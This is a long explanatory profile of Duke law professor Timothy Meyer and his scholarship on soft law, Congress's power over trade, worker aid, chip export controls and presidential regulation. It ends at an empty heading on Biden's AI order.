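# Timothy Meyer, scholar of international trade law at Duke

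## Education, government service and early work on international agreements

Timothy Meyer is an American legal scholar who holds the Richard Allen/Cravath chair in international business law at Duke University School of Law. He writes about how governments design international agreements and how the US Constitution divides power over trade between Congress and the President. That division used to interest mainly specialists, but recent presidents have changed that by using old statutes on emergencies and national security to set tariffs, restrict sales of technology to China and make rules for AI developers. Each use has raised the question of whether Congress gave them that power. Meyer's articles address this question, which drew him into the Supreme Court's 2025–2026 case on tariffs.

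### Training and government service

Meyer's father was a lawyer, and Meyer told Grace Renshaw, who profiled him for Vanderbilt Law School, that he grew up sure he would never become one. He took a BA and an MA in history at Stanford in 2003, then went to Berkeley to study law as a social science. Meyer (2014), a curriculum vitae from his years at the University of Georgia, lists a fellowship on nuclear policy, a year at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a summer with the Defense Department's lawyers during his time at Berkeley. It also lists a JD with the class of 2007, in which he ranked first, and a PhD in Jurisprudence and Social Policy in 2008. He wrote his dissertation on the evolution of international law. Andrew Guzman, a Berkeley law professor with a doctorate in economics, co-chaired the dissertation committee and soon became his co-author.

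From August 2007 to August 2008 Meyer clerked in Denver for Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit and since 2017 a justice of the Supreme Court. In October 2008 he joined the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser as an attorney-adviser. The office advises the department on all legal questions raised by its work. Its lawyers negotiate and draft international agreements, help write statutes and executive orders, and represent the United States before international tribunals. According to the department's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser* (2007), the office had about 175 permanent attorneys and hired 12 to 14 a year from nearly 1,000 applicants.

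Meyer's own work covered commercial arbitration, overseas real estate deals and talks with foreign governments on diplomatic law, according to the American Law Institute's member page *Timothy Meyer*. He spent about ten days a month abroad. He told Renshaw that he enjoyed the work but found it reactive, with no room for long projects, and that he wanted to study how international legal processes function as a system. He left in July 2010, after less than two years, and became an assistant professor at the University of Georgia School of Law that August. He taught trade law, international environmental law and constitutional law there before moving to Vanderbilt in 2015.

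### Why states make promises that do not bind them

In his first articles, Meyer examined a puzzle he had also met in practice. Governments spend months negotiating a text, then sign it even though it states that it does not bind them. The Basel Accords on bank regulation and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are examples. Companies rarely do this with important final agreements. It would be odd, for instance, for General Motors to sign contracts with its main suppliers that no court could enforce. States often choose non-binding agreements even though they have more reason than companies to want strong promises, since no world police force enforces even formal treaties.

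Lawyers call such commitments soft law. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) use the term for nonbinding texts that shape how states understand a binding rule, and for nonbinding promises that create expectations about future conduct. Prosper Weil, a French jurist, wrote in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Guzman and Meyer reply that a text can have legal effects without binding anyone. American courts, for example, consult congressional committee reports when they interpret a statute, though nobody thinks the reports are themselves law. Their argument seems right, although their definition also includes the rulings of international courts, which most writers keep separate from soft law.

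Guzman and Meyer also found fault with existing explanations for why states choose nonbinding agreements. One was that cautious states want to keep their options open. But a nonbinding agreement also weakens the other side's promises, so it may increase a state's risk. Another was that binding agreements are too hard to get through a legislature. Guzman and Meyer replied that most governments face no such obstacle, and that even an American president can choose between seeking two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, asking for simple majorities in both houses, and, for some agreements, acting on his own authority.

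Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations instead. The simplest, which they regard as the least significant, is coordination. For example, twenty-seven states inspect ships in port under a common procedure, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and none gains by departing from it. Any form of agreement would work, so officials may as well choose the one with the least paperwork.

Their loss avoidance theory is more interesting, and it rests on the penalties states face for breaking agreements. When a company breaches a contract, a court orders it to pay damages, so the other party gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation. If Russia cheats on an arms agreement with the United States, other governments will trust Russian promises less, but the United States does not gain what Russia loses. Retaliation is worse still, because it also harms the state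 that retaliates.

Guzman and Meyer give the reasoning without figures, but small numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to two states together if both keep it, and only 4 if one of them breaks it. Breaking a treaty costs the violator a further 6 in reputation, while breaking a nonbinding accord costs it 1. Nobody collects either loss. A state will break its word when it gains more from the breach than it loses in reputation, which leaves three possibilities:

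| What a state would gain by a breach | Joint value under a treaty | Joint value under a nonbinding accord |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Between 1 and 6 | 10 | 3 |
| More than 6 | −2 | 3 |

When the temptation to break the promise is small, the treaty and the accord produce the same result. When it is moderate, the state keeps its promise only under the treaty, which leaves the pair better off by 7. When it is large, the state breaks its promise under either agreement, and the treaty leaves the pair worse off by 5. The better choice therefore depends on how likely each temptation is. If the chances of a small, moderate and large temptation are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the treaty is worth 8.8 on average and the accord 7.9. If the chances of a moderate and a large temptation are swapped, the treaty's average falls to 7.6 while the accord's stays at 7.9, so the two states should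 prefer the accord.

Damages would remove the problem, which is why General Motors signs enforceable contracts. If the violator had to give its 6 to the victim, the joint value after a breach would stay at 4, and the treaty would never be worse than the alternative.

The logic is sound but hard to test, because nobody can observe the odds that negotiators had in mind, and the theory can fit almost any choice they made if one assumes the right odds. The size of the reputational penalty is also uncertain. Guzman and Meyer acknowledge that scholars still disagree about whether a state has one reputation or several, and about whether a bad reputation belongs to the country or to the government then in power.

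Their third explanation, which they call the delegation theory, is about changing the rules later. It has nothing to do with Congress delegating power to the President. Most international agreements need everyone's consent to amend, so a single state can block an improvement. If the agreement is nonbinding, a state that wants a different rule can openly depart from the old one with only modest consequences and see whether the others follow. Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law for this reason when they doubt that the current rule will suit future conditions, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and can expect one state or a small group to take the lead. States lose some equality this way, because giving each of them a veto is fair, though slow. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, had already concluded that soft law favors efficiency over that kind of fairness.

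Guzman and Meyer take their example from nuclear export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had forty-five member states, coordinates its members' rules on selling nuclear materials through nonbinding guidelines. It formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India without going to the group first. Congress changed American law to permit the deal in December 2006, and in September 2008 the group allowed the trade despite complaints from several members. The case shows that a powerful state can amend a nonbinding rule by breaking it, though not that the new rule was better. Guzman and Meyer concede that other states may go along with a change that leaves them worse off.

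The last explanation concerns international courts and organizations. Guzman and Meyer had introduced the idea a year earlier in *International Common Law* (2009), using the UN Human Rights Committee as their example. States that want stricter rules than others will sign can settle for a vague treaty that everyone accepts and set up a body to interpret it. Its interpretations bind few states or none, but they change what all the parties think the treaty requires. In 1994, the Committee found that Tasmania's sodomy laws violated the main treaty on civil and political rights. A year later it criticized similar laws in some American states, although the United States had never agreed to let it hear individual complaints.

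Guzman and Meyer apply the same reasoning to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States pushed for a stronger system of trade courts in the 1990s because it expected their rulings to favor free trade. Guzman and Meyer warned that sponsors of such a court give up control over it and may come to resent its decisions. Their warning proved accurate for the United States, which by December 2019 had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body that it could no longer hear appeals.

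In the same year as the soft law article, Meyer (2010) published *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* on his own. In it, he asks what a state should want from an agreement if it expects to grow stronger. Such a state could get better terms by waiting. If the agreement is hard to leave, signing now locks the state into terms that reflect its present weakness, so it will ask for something in return. Its partners can offer it a larger share of the benefits, or make leaving easier with a withdrawal clause, an expiry date or a nonbinding form. Meyer uses this argument to explain why weak agreements often grow stricter with time, and why states with poor records of compliance sometimes join agreements as readily as states with good ones.

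Guzman and Meyer planned to expand their joint work into a book. Meyer (2012) listed it in an earlier CV as *International Order Without Law*. By October 2014 it was called *Goldilocks Globalism*, and scholars met to discuss the manuscript, according to Temple Law School's *Top Scholars Gather at Temple to Address Role of Soft Law*. Oxford University Press was to publish it in 2015. Guzman (2021) still listed it as forthcoming, as *Goldilocks Governance*, and in May 2026 Duke Law's faculty page *Timothy Meyer* still listed it as forthcoming under the title *Goldilocks Globalism*. The book does not seem to have been published. Guzman and Meyer (2016) did publish a handbook chapter, *Soft law*, which summarizes their research and extends it to bodies such as the UN General Assembly.

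### Congress's power over trade and the statutes that lend it out

Meyer's later work shifts from agreements between countries to who may act for the United States. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to lay duties, which are taxes on imports, and to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Together these make up the foreign commerce power. The President has no general power of his own to set tariffs.

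In practice Congress has delegated much of this authority through statutes that let the President or an agency exercise part of its power. The Supreme Court has long allowed this if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the executive, a phrase from a 1928 tariff case. Since 1934 Congress has mostly left presidents to negotiate tariff rates within limits it sets. Five bodies of law matter most for the disputes Meyer writes about.

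The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) allows a President who has declared a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad to block or regulate a wide range of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions, and its text does not mention tariffs.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates, and if it finds a threat, the President may restrict the product, usually with a tariff or a quota. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers unfair conduct by foreign governments, such as breaking a trade agreement or discriminating against American business. It lets the US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, respond with duties or other restrictions.

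The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct scarce materials, pay to expand production, collect information from industry and require domestic companies to fill defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses, and it can refuse the license. These export controls cover advanced chips bound for China.

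Most of these powers depend on a condition, such as an emergency, a threat to security or an unfair practice, and the executive branch decides whether the condition holds. Courts have seldom questioned that judgment. Congress can take a power back, but it has needed a new law to do so since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the procedure Congress had used to cancel executive actions without the President's signature. The President can veto such a law, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

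## Work at Vanderbilt on trade, inequality and the role of Congress

Meyer taught at Vanderbilt from 2015 and directed its International Legal Studies Program. He arrived just before trade became a central issue in American politics. In the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which President Obama had signed with eleven other countries. In much of his writing at Vanderbilt, Meyer tried to explain that backlash. He argued that people who lost from trade received too little of the gains, and that Congress had given away so much of its power over foreign commerce that they had few ways to ask for more.

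He worked out the second reason with Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor who had written a book on the Constitution and the middle class. Sitaraman later joined him in studying how presidents use security powers to regulate the economy.

### Trade as domestic policy and as foreign policy

Meyer and Sitaraman (2019), in *Trade and the Separation of Powers*, describe two paradigms for trade. In the domestic economics paradigm, a tariff is a way to raise revenue, protect an industry or support wages, and the decision belongs to Congress, whose members answer to particular places and businesses. In the foreign affairs paradigm, a tariff is something to bargain with, trade agreements reward allies or put pressure on rivals, and the decision belongs to the President, who negotiates for the whole country. Almost any tariff fits both descriptions, since a duty that protects an American factory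 also shuts out a foreign competitor. People's views on who should decide therefore depend largely on which paradigm they adopt.

The domestic view prevailed until the early twentieth century. Before the Constitution, the national government could not set a tariff unless every state agreed, and Rhode Island refused. States taxed their citizens heavily instead, which led to revolts. The first Congress passed a tariff in 1789 as its second law. A century later Congress was still setting rates product by product, with entries for camphor, chalk and chloroform in the McKinley Tariff of 1890. In 1880 the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, resolved that setting tariffs by treaty would violate the Constitution.

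Congress later had less reason to keep setting tariffs itself. The income tax replaced the tariff as the government's main source of money, and customs and excise taxes fell from 90 percent of federal revenue in 1880 to 25 percent in 1930. That year Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, which raised average rates by about a fifth. Other countries retaliated, and American imports and exports each fell by roughly 40 percent in two years. The Depression would have cut trade anyway, but politicians blamed the tariff. In 1934 Congress passed a three-page law that let the President cut rates by up to half in agreements with other countries.

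The Cold War gave presidents a reason to use this power generously. American factories had few rivals after 1945, and opening the American market helped keep allies on the Western side. In 1947 President Truman relied on the 1934 law to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner. Congress never approved the agreement, and when it renewed the President's negotiating power in the 1950s, it added a sentence stating that it neither approved nor disapproved of the GATT.

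Meyer and Sitaraman argue that trade policy moved away from both paradigms after the Cold War. Presidents pursued freer trade because it would make the country richer overall, often without a specific foreign policy aim and without much thought for who would lose. When China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States lost more manufacturing jobs than it had because of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), yet Congress never formally voted on China's membership. The example is weaker than they suggest, because Congress had its real chance to object in 2000, when it voted to give China normal tariff rates permanently.

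The TPP fits their argument better. The government forecast that it would add only 0.15 percent to annual output after fifteen years, so Obama defended it mainly as a way to write the region's trade rules before China did. Negotiators kept the drafts secret from the public but showed them to advisory committees, where 480 of the 566 members were industry lobbyists or corporate executives. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that this process made agreements easier to conclude but left them with few defenders. The people who stood to lose could not bargain for anything in return, so they had no reason to support the result.

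This probably explains part of the backlash but cannot explain all of it. Meyer (2017), in *Saving the Political Consensus in Favor of Free Trade*, had described the same turn against trade in Europe, where the American separation of powers does not apply. France and Germany insisted that thirty-eight national and regional parliaments approve the European Union's agreement with Canada, but the agreement was still unpopular. A larger role for legislatures may help trade agreements win public support, but does not guarantee it.

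### The case for presidential control

Defenders of presidential control over trade usually start from the Smoot-Hawley tariff. A member of Congress who wins protection for a local factory gets the credit at home, while consumers everywhere share the cost. If enough members trade votes, each gets a tariff and the country ends up poorer. A President elected by the whole country has more reason to consider the effect on everyone, and also has expert staff and can act quickly and in secret. This argument has some force, since presidents of both parties mostly lowered trade barriers from 1934 until Trump took office.

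Meyer and Sitaraman argue convincingly that expertise, speed and secrecy matter less in trade than in war or diplomacy. The executive branch also knows more than Congress about drugs and banks, but nobody concludes that the President should write the laws on them. Trade talks are seldom urgent, and the round that created the WTO lasted from 1986 to 1994. The foreign governments in a negotiation already have the draft, so classifying it mainly hides it from Americans.

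Meyer and Sitaraman's answer on the national interest is less complete. They point out that a President needs a winning coalition rather than the support of the whole nation, and that a lobby that wins over the White House may not need to persuade anyone else. In 2018, for example, Trump put tariffs on imported solar panels that seemed likely to help a few manufacturers and hurt the rest of the American solar industry. This shows that interest groups can capture presidents too, but not that Congress would resist them better. They accept that Congress has usually been the more protectionist branch.

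More fundamentally, they reply that trade policy has purposes other than making the country as rich as possible. They argue that the Constitution gives power over trade to Congress, with its many local interests, so that people who might lose will have a say. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about total income, but it is a better answer to someone who wants trade agreements to last.

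### What Congress could take back

Under the fast track procedure, which dates from 1974, the President negotiates a trade agreement and Congress votes yes or no, without amendments. Meyer and Sitaraman think Congress gave up much of its control over trade deals by adopting this procedure, although many scholars regard it as the moment when Congress reasserted itself. Before 1974, the President had no special authority to make deals on barriers other than tariffs, such as product standards and customs rules. Those deals had to pass as ordinary bills, which members could amend. When President Johnson negotiated changes to the way the United States valued imports, Congress refused to carry them out.

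Returning agreements to the ordinary process would produce fewer of them, though probably with broader support. It would also make negotiating harder. Johnson's failure damaged the credibility of American negotiators, and a foreign government has little reason to make its best offer if Congress may rewrite the deal.

Trade wars raise the same problem more sharply, because the President can start one without asking Congress. In March 2018 Trump used Section 232 to put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. The statute defines national security so broadly that it covers the effect of imports on a single industry. Trump later doubled the rates for Turkey alone, partly to secure the release of an American pastor. Meyer made the argument about Congress to practicing lawyers in *The Power to Declare (Trade) War* (Daily Journal, 2018).

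Meyer and Sitaraman point to a bill by Bob Corker, then a Republican senator, as a possible remedy. At present, a tariff the President imposes under Section 232 stands unless Congress passes a law against it, usually over the President's veto. Corker's bill would have made the tariff a proposal that Congress had to vote on quickly and that failed unless a majority of each house approved it. Congress did not pass the bill.

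The power to leave an agreement matters even if no president uses it. If Trump could have ended NAFTA alone, he could have offered Congress a replacement that it liked less than NAFTA but more than no agreement, and Congress would have had to accept it. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that Congress could use its foreign commerce power to forbid a president to withdraw from a trade agreement, but it has rarely tried. Most laws implementing recent agreements expire if the United States leaves, which implies that Congress expected presidents to be able to withdraw.

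Those clauses may be unconstitutional. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a President cannot cancel parts of a statute on his own, and a withdrawal that ends a whole statute looks similar. A President might therefore release the United States from its promises to other countries but still have to apply the domestic laws written to comply with them. This is most likely with the WTO, because the law that carries out its agreements has no expiry clause.

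Trade agreements also affect the powers of American states. International law holds the national government responsible for what states and cities do, even when it cannot control them. The European Union won a WTO case over Washington State's subsidies to Boeing, and in 2016 India challenged state and local support for renewable energy. Congress allows the President to sue a state whose law breaks WTO rules, but Meyer and Sitaraman knew of no President who had done so. Congress could tell negotiators to leave common kinds of state law alone, or it could decide which state laws trade agreements should override. Meyer and Sitaraman complain that it has done neither, but they do not say which it should choose.

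Part of the article returns to soft law, the subject of Meyer's early work with Guzman, and examines its effects in the United States, where officials can use it to avoid Congress. American agencies must normally publish proposed rules and respond to public comments. When the Federal Reserve wrote rules to carry out the first Basel Accord on banks, it rejected some comments because they conflicted with what it had already agreed with other governments. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that agencies should not reject comments for this reason unless Congress authorized the negotiations.

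### Who gains from trade

In his 2017 essay, Meyer accepts the standard economic view that trade makes countries richer, that technology disrupts more jobs than imports do, and that domestic policy is the most efficient way to share the gains. But he writes that voters blame trade, and that politicians, not economists, make trade rules.

Since NAFTA, American negotiators had responded to fears about jobs by putting labor and environmental standards into trade agreements. These were meant to raise standards in countries such as Mexico and did little for people already out of work in the United States. The main domestic program, trade adjustment assistance, gives financial help to workers who lose their jobs because of trade. Meyer cites studies suggesting it is ineffective.

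Meyer proposes that future trade agreements include an "Economic Development Chapter". Each government would measure what it gained and lost from trade, and where, and report the figures to a committee of independent experts. It would then have to spend an amount tied to the losses on programs of its choice, such as schools or roads. If its reported losses fell from $3 billion to $1 billion, its obligation would fall too. If it did not spend the money, the other members could bring a case against it and eventually raise their tariffs on its goods.

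The plan would give people who lose from trade a reason to support agreements, but it has two weaknesses. A government that must pay according to the losses it reports has a reason to understate them. Enforcement would also depend on a country such as Canada raising tariffs on American goods because the United States had spent too little on its own people. Meyer answers that trading partners would benefit from stability, since a country that helped people who lost from trade would be less likely to demand new terms. But Canada would see that benefit only later, while a tariff dispute would cost it money immediately.

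Three years later, in *Misaligned Lawmaking*, Meyer (2020) offered a more general explanation of why help for workers falls short. Since 1962, he argues, every new American trade deal has rested on the same bargain, in which Congress lets the President lower trade barriers and in return provides aid for workers who lose their jobs. But the trade agreements have no end date, while the aid expires every few years. Supporters of free trade can therefore keep what they have won and move on to the next agreement, while supporters of the workers have to get the aid renewed again and again in a Congress where blocking a bill is easy.

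Meyer calls this the Misalignment Thesis. When a bargain joins two policies, the one that must be renewed more often or with more difficulty will lose out over time. He also applies the idea to deregulation in transportation, telecommunications and healthcare. Later events fit his prediction. The aid program's authority ran out in July 2022 and the Labor Department stopped accepting new petitions, while the trade agreements stayed in force.

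Meyer proposes putting trade agreements and aid to workers on the same renewal schedule. He therefore supported the first Trump administration's proposal, opposed by most commentators, to limit the life of agreements such as NAFTA. NAFTA's replacement has a sixteen-year term that its members can renew. If worker aid came up for renewal at the same time, supporters of each would need the other side's votes. The drawback is that businesses could no longer count on the trade rules lasting, and a Congress hostile to both policies could let them lapse together.

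Kathleen Claussen, then at the University of Miami and later Meyer's co-author, responded in *Our Trade Law System* (2020). She agrees with his diagnosis but objects to treating it separately from the rest of trade law. A House committee's collection of trade statutes draws on more than seventy acts, fewer than half of which deal only with trade. Agencies also make agreements with foreign governments, often without Congress's knowledge. She argues that reformers who fix one program at a time will miss how the parts affect each other.

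Claussen's main example is tariff law. The President's power to negotiate lower tariffs expires and comes with conditions, while his powers to raise them for reasons such as security have no time limit and few checks. Claussen warned that a President could make these exceptions his main trade policy, and in 2025 Trump did so on a much larger scale than before. The comparison makes Meyer's thesis more useful because it suggests that the same mismatch that leaves worker aid underfunded also pushes presidents toward tariffs.

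She does not want Congress to put all of trade law into one bill. She notes that export controls work well enough under their own statutes because they do not depend on trade agreements the way worker aid does. Reformers then have the hard job of deciding which policies belong together, and for this she relies largely on Meyer's own test of whether one policy creates a need for the other.

### Trade rules and the environment

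The environmental standards in American trade agreements address the fear that a country will neglect its own environmental laws to make its exports cheaper. Meyer, quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Ensuring trade agreements don’t undermine environmental protections* (2018), described their purpose as preventing "a global race to the bottom". In *Free Trade, Fair Trade, and Selective Enforcement* (2018), he found that governments also enforce trade law selectively, often against products that are better for the environment.

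Governments bring cases against subsidies for renewable energy but leave subsidies for fossil fuels largely alone. They also treat subsidies for farmed fish more harshly than those for wild-caught fish. As a result, cleaner products take longer to become competitive. Meyer suggests a central enforcement process at the WTO and changes to the investigations countries conduct before putting extra duties on imports. Even-handed enforcement would remove cleaner products' disadvantage, but it could also lead to more cases against fossil fuel subsidies without any new money for wind or solar power. Governments that subsidize their own oil and gas also have little reason to agree to these changes.

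Meyer later worked with Todd Tucker on using trade rules to reduce emissions. Their Green Steel Deal called for the United States and the European Union to cooperate on carbon border measures for steel, which are charges on imports based on how much carbon dioxide was released in making them. At $50 a ton of carbon dioxide, the charge would be $100 on steel whose production released two tons and $25 on steel whose production released half a ton. Cleaner mills would then be less likely to lose sales to dirtier foreign competitors. Duke University's page *Timothy Lanier Meyer* lists two articles on trade and climate from 2022, including "A Pragmatic Approach to Carbon Border Measures". In the United States such a charge would be a duty on imports, so a President who wanted one would need a new law from Congress or authority under an existing one.

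## The move to Duke and the work on technology controls and AI rules

Meyer moved from Vanderbilt to Duke in 2022. He holds the Cravath chair, co-directs the law school's Center for International and Comparative Law, and sits on the editorial board of the *American Journal of International Law*. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes influential guides to American law. According to Duke Law, the European Union lists him as a potential chair of arbitrations under its trade agreements, and he has testified before the Senate committees on foreign relations and the judiciary.

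He continued to write with Sitaraman, who stayed at Vanderbilt. They had argued in 2019 that Congress should take back control of trade. By 2023 the Supreme Court was reading broad statutes more strictly, and they asked how this would affect the economic powers that presidents use in the name of security.

### Sanctions, tariffs and the major questions doctrine

Judges normally decide whether a statute allows an executive action by working out what its words mean. Under the major questions doctrine, they first ask whether the action has great economic and political significance. They are more likely to think so if the executive has never used the statute that way. If they decide it does, the action fails unless Congress clearly authorized it. Between 2021 and 2023, the Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject a pandemic ban on evictions, a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, a plan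 to cut power plant emissions and the cancellation of student loans.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett defends the doctrine as common sense. In her example, a parent who tells a babysitter to make sure the children have fun has not agreed to a costly trip to an amusement park.

Meyer and Sitaraman (2023), in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, reply that the doctrine reverses an older rule. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that the Court overruled in 2024, an agency could adopt any reasonable reading of an unclear statute, whereas under the major questions doctrine the agency loses if the statute is unclear.

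This worried them because Congress wrote the main security statutes very broadly, and presidents have used them for measures at least as large as those the Court struck down. In 2022 Biden used IEEPA to ban imports of Russian oil and gasoline, which had totaled about $13 billion in 2021, and the ban helped push gasoline prices to record highs. Meyer and Sitaraman also cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the tariffs of Trump's first term cost the average household $1,277 in 2020. They add that no president had used Section 232 to impose a tariff in the 56 years before Trump did.

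Technology bans raise the same problem. In 2019 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to keep out communications technology from foreign adversaries if it threatened security, and let the department decide which countries, companies and products to cover. A year later he ordered bans on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. More than 100 million Americans were using TikTok each month. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the 2019 system more novel than the emissions plan the Court rejected.

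### Chip exports to China

The most important technology restriction of the period came in October 2022, when the US government used export controls to sharply limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025), officials wanted to deny China the chips behind its military modernization and surveillance systems. Companies also need such chips to train AI. American rules reach far beyond the United States because chip production depends on a few suppliers. American firms lead in chip design, and the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines partly from components made in California and Connecticut. The Biden administration issued more controls in 2023 and again in January 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

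Bradford and her co-authors, who thank Meyer among others for interviews or comments, argue that domestic institutions shaped this choice. They expect the United States to keep preferring export controls, which the executive can lead, to large-scale industrial policy. Meyer made a similar argument in 2019, that Trump used tariffs to address economic insecurity at home partly because he could impose them himself, while subsidies would have needed Congress.

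Meyer and Sitaraman's 2023 article does not discuss the chip controls, and its warning applies to them less clearly than to tariffs. The 2018 export control law expressly authorizes licensing for sales of this kind, which is a stronger legal basis than presidents had for banning TikTok. A skeptical judge could still object that Congress never specifically approved cutting off a whole country from a class of chips.

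Whether the chip controls would survive in court depends on how specific a statute has to be. Meyer and Sitaraman make this point about limits on Chinese investment. Congress has not explicitly authorized a general system of advance restrictions, but it has clearly authorized presidents to restrict investments that threaten security. Meyer and Sitaraman suggest that courts could ask whether Congress authorized this broader power. If courts did the same for exports, the chip controls would almost certainly survive.

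### Whether judges should decide

Meyer and Sitaraman think judges are badly placed to review such measures. A judge knows little about how a sanction will affect a war or a negotiation, and whether a policy seems significant depends partly on what the judge thinks of it. Opponents would sue wherever they expected a friendly court, and a foreign government under sanctions could hold out in the hope that a court would lift them. Without the power to freeze Iranian assets, Carter would have had much less to trade for the American hostages whom Iran released in 1981.

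They add that presidents who lose economic tools may turn to drone strikes or limited air strikes. This is the weakest part of their case, since they cite no president who used force because a court blocked a sanction.

The Court could avoid these problems by exempting foreign affairs from the doctrine. Lawyers call such deference foreign affairs exceptionalism. Meyer and Sitaraman expect it to fail because the same action is often both foreign and domestic. Using the Defense Production Act to expand chip production at home, for example, supports American industry and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. An exemption would also tempt presidents to use foreign affairs statutes for domestic purposes. Carter did this in 1980, when he imposed a Section 232 fee on imported oil but designed it so that the cost fell on domestic oil too.

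They would prefer that Congress write more precise laws, but they doubt that it will. Failing that, they want courts to strike down only actions that conflict with what Congress wrote or intended. They doubt that courts will do this either, and predict that judges will choose case by case when to apply the doctrine.

The argument seems at odds with their 2019 case for Congress. They answer that the President has no economic power of his own and acts as Congress's agent, but that Congress may give its agent broad instructions. This is consistent, but it makes a President who stretches those instructions harder to stop. Courts can still stop him through ordinary interpretation of the statute, which three justices relied on when the Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026.

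Eitan Ezra, then a law student at Columbia, thought the alarm was misplaced. In *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation* (2025), he argues that the Supreme Court already favors presidents in security cases. When a statute has two possible readings, the Court picks the one that gives the President more power. Ezra calls this the Reverse Major Questions Doctrine. He argues that the Court does this to avoid deciding whether the Constitution gives the President that power directly, which it would have to do if the statute did not authorize the action.

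His clearest example is *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the 1981 case on the Iranian hostage deal. As part of the deal, the United States suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorize this but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A lower court had instead relied on the President's constitutional powers, which Ezra thinks the Supreme Court wanted to avoid doing.

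The theory fits tariffs less well. The foreign commerce power belongs to Congress, so a court that finds no statutory authority for a tariff can simply rule that the president lacks the power to impose it. Ezra opens with Trump's 2019 threat to use IEEPA for tariffs on Mexico, starting at 5 percent and rising to 25, and suggests that courts would probably have read the statute generously. When the Court ruled on IEEPA tariffs the next year, it read the statute narrowly.

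*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, an unsigned Harvard Law Review note published after that ruling, in June 2026, welcomes what Meyer and Sitaraman feared. It proposes applying the doctrine to security measures that aim to reshape the American economy, while leaving more room for traditional sanctions. Its author reads *Dames & Moore* more narrowly than Ezra does, as a decision about claims settlements that depended on a 1949 statute and decades of practice.

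The note gives many examples of how presidents' aims have changed. Carter and Reagan used Section 232 to stop oil imports from Iran and Libya during disputes with those governments. Trump used it in 2018 to support domestic steel and aluminum production. Biden blocked the $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel, reportedly siding with his domestic political advisers over his national security adviser and his secretaries of state and defense. If the aim is to rebuild an industry over many years, the President has little need for speed or secrecy. The note takes part of this argument from Meyer and Sitaraman's own 2019 article.

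This reply is strong when the purpose is plainly domestic but less helpful in mixed cases, such as Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to expand production of solar cells and heat pumps, which was partly a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The chip controls are also a mixed case because they target a rival's military, as older sanctions did, but respond to long-term competition rather than a single crisis.

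### Rules made by the President alone

In 2023, Meyer and Sitaraman warned that strict judicial review of agencies and lenient review of foreign affairs would push presidents toward their security powers. In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) argue that this is already happening. They define presidential regulation as a President's use of his own powers, from statutes or the Constitution, to regulate the American economy in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate or direct. They distinguish it from presidential administration, a term associated with Justice Elena Kagan, in which a President tells agencies how to use powers that Congress gave them.

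In presidential regulation, the President acts on his own authority, courts review his actions less strictly than an agency's, and he faces fewer procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comments, does not apply to him.

Washington and Lincoln both restricted trade in wartime, and later presidents used statutes on tariffs and emergencies. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the practice became a normal way to govern the domestic economy only under Trump and Biden. For example, Trump restricted foreign equipment in the electricity grid, and Biden limited sales of Americans' personal data.

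They give four causes. Polarization has left Congress unable to pass much, and both parties have come to accept broader theories of presidential power. The Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. It still defers to presidents on foreign affairs, which are hard to separate from domestic ones. A President who expects an agency's rule to fail in court therefore has a reason to issue a similar one himself as a security measure. Richard Murphy, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend new scholarship, thinks the decline of Congress matters most. He seems right, since presidents would have less reason to stretch old statutes if Congress passed new ones.

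Meyer and Sitaraman criticize presidential regulation as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or agency rules. Its defenders can answer, as they do on trade, that the whole country elects the President. Meyer and Sitaraman reply that an agency must hear from the people its rule affects, while a President can choose whom to consult.

### Biden's order on AI

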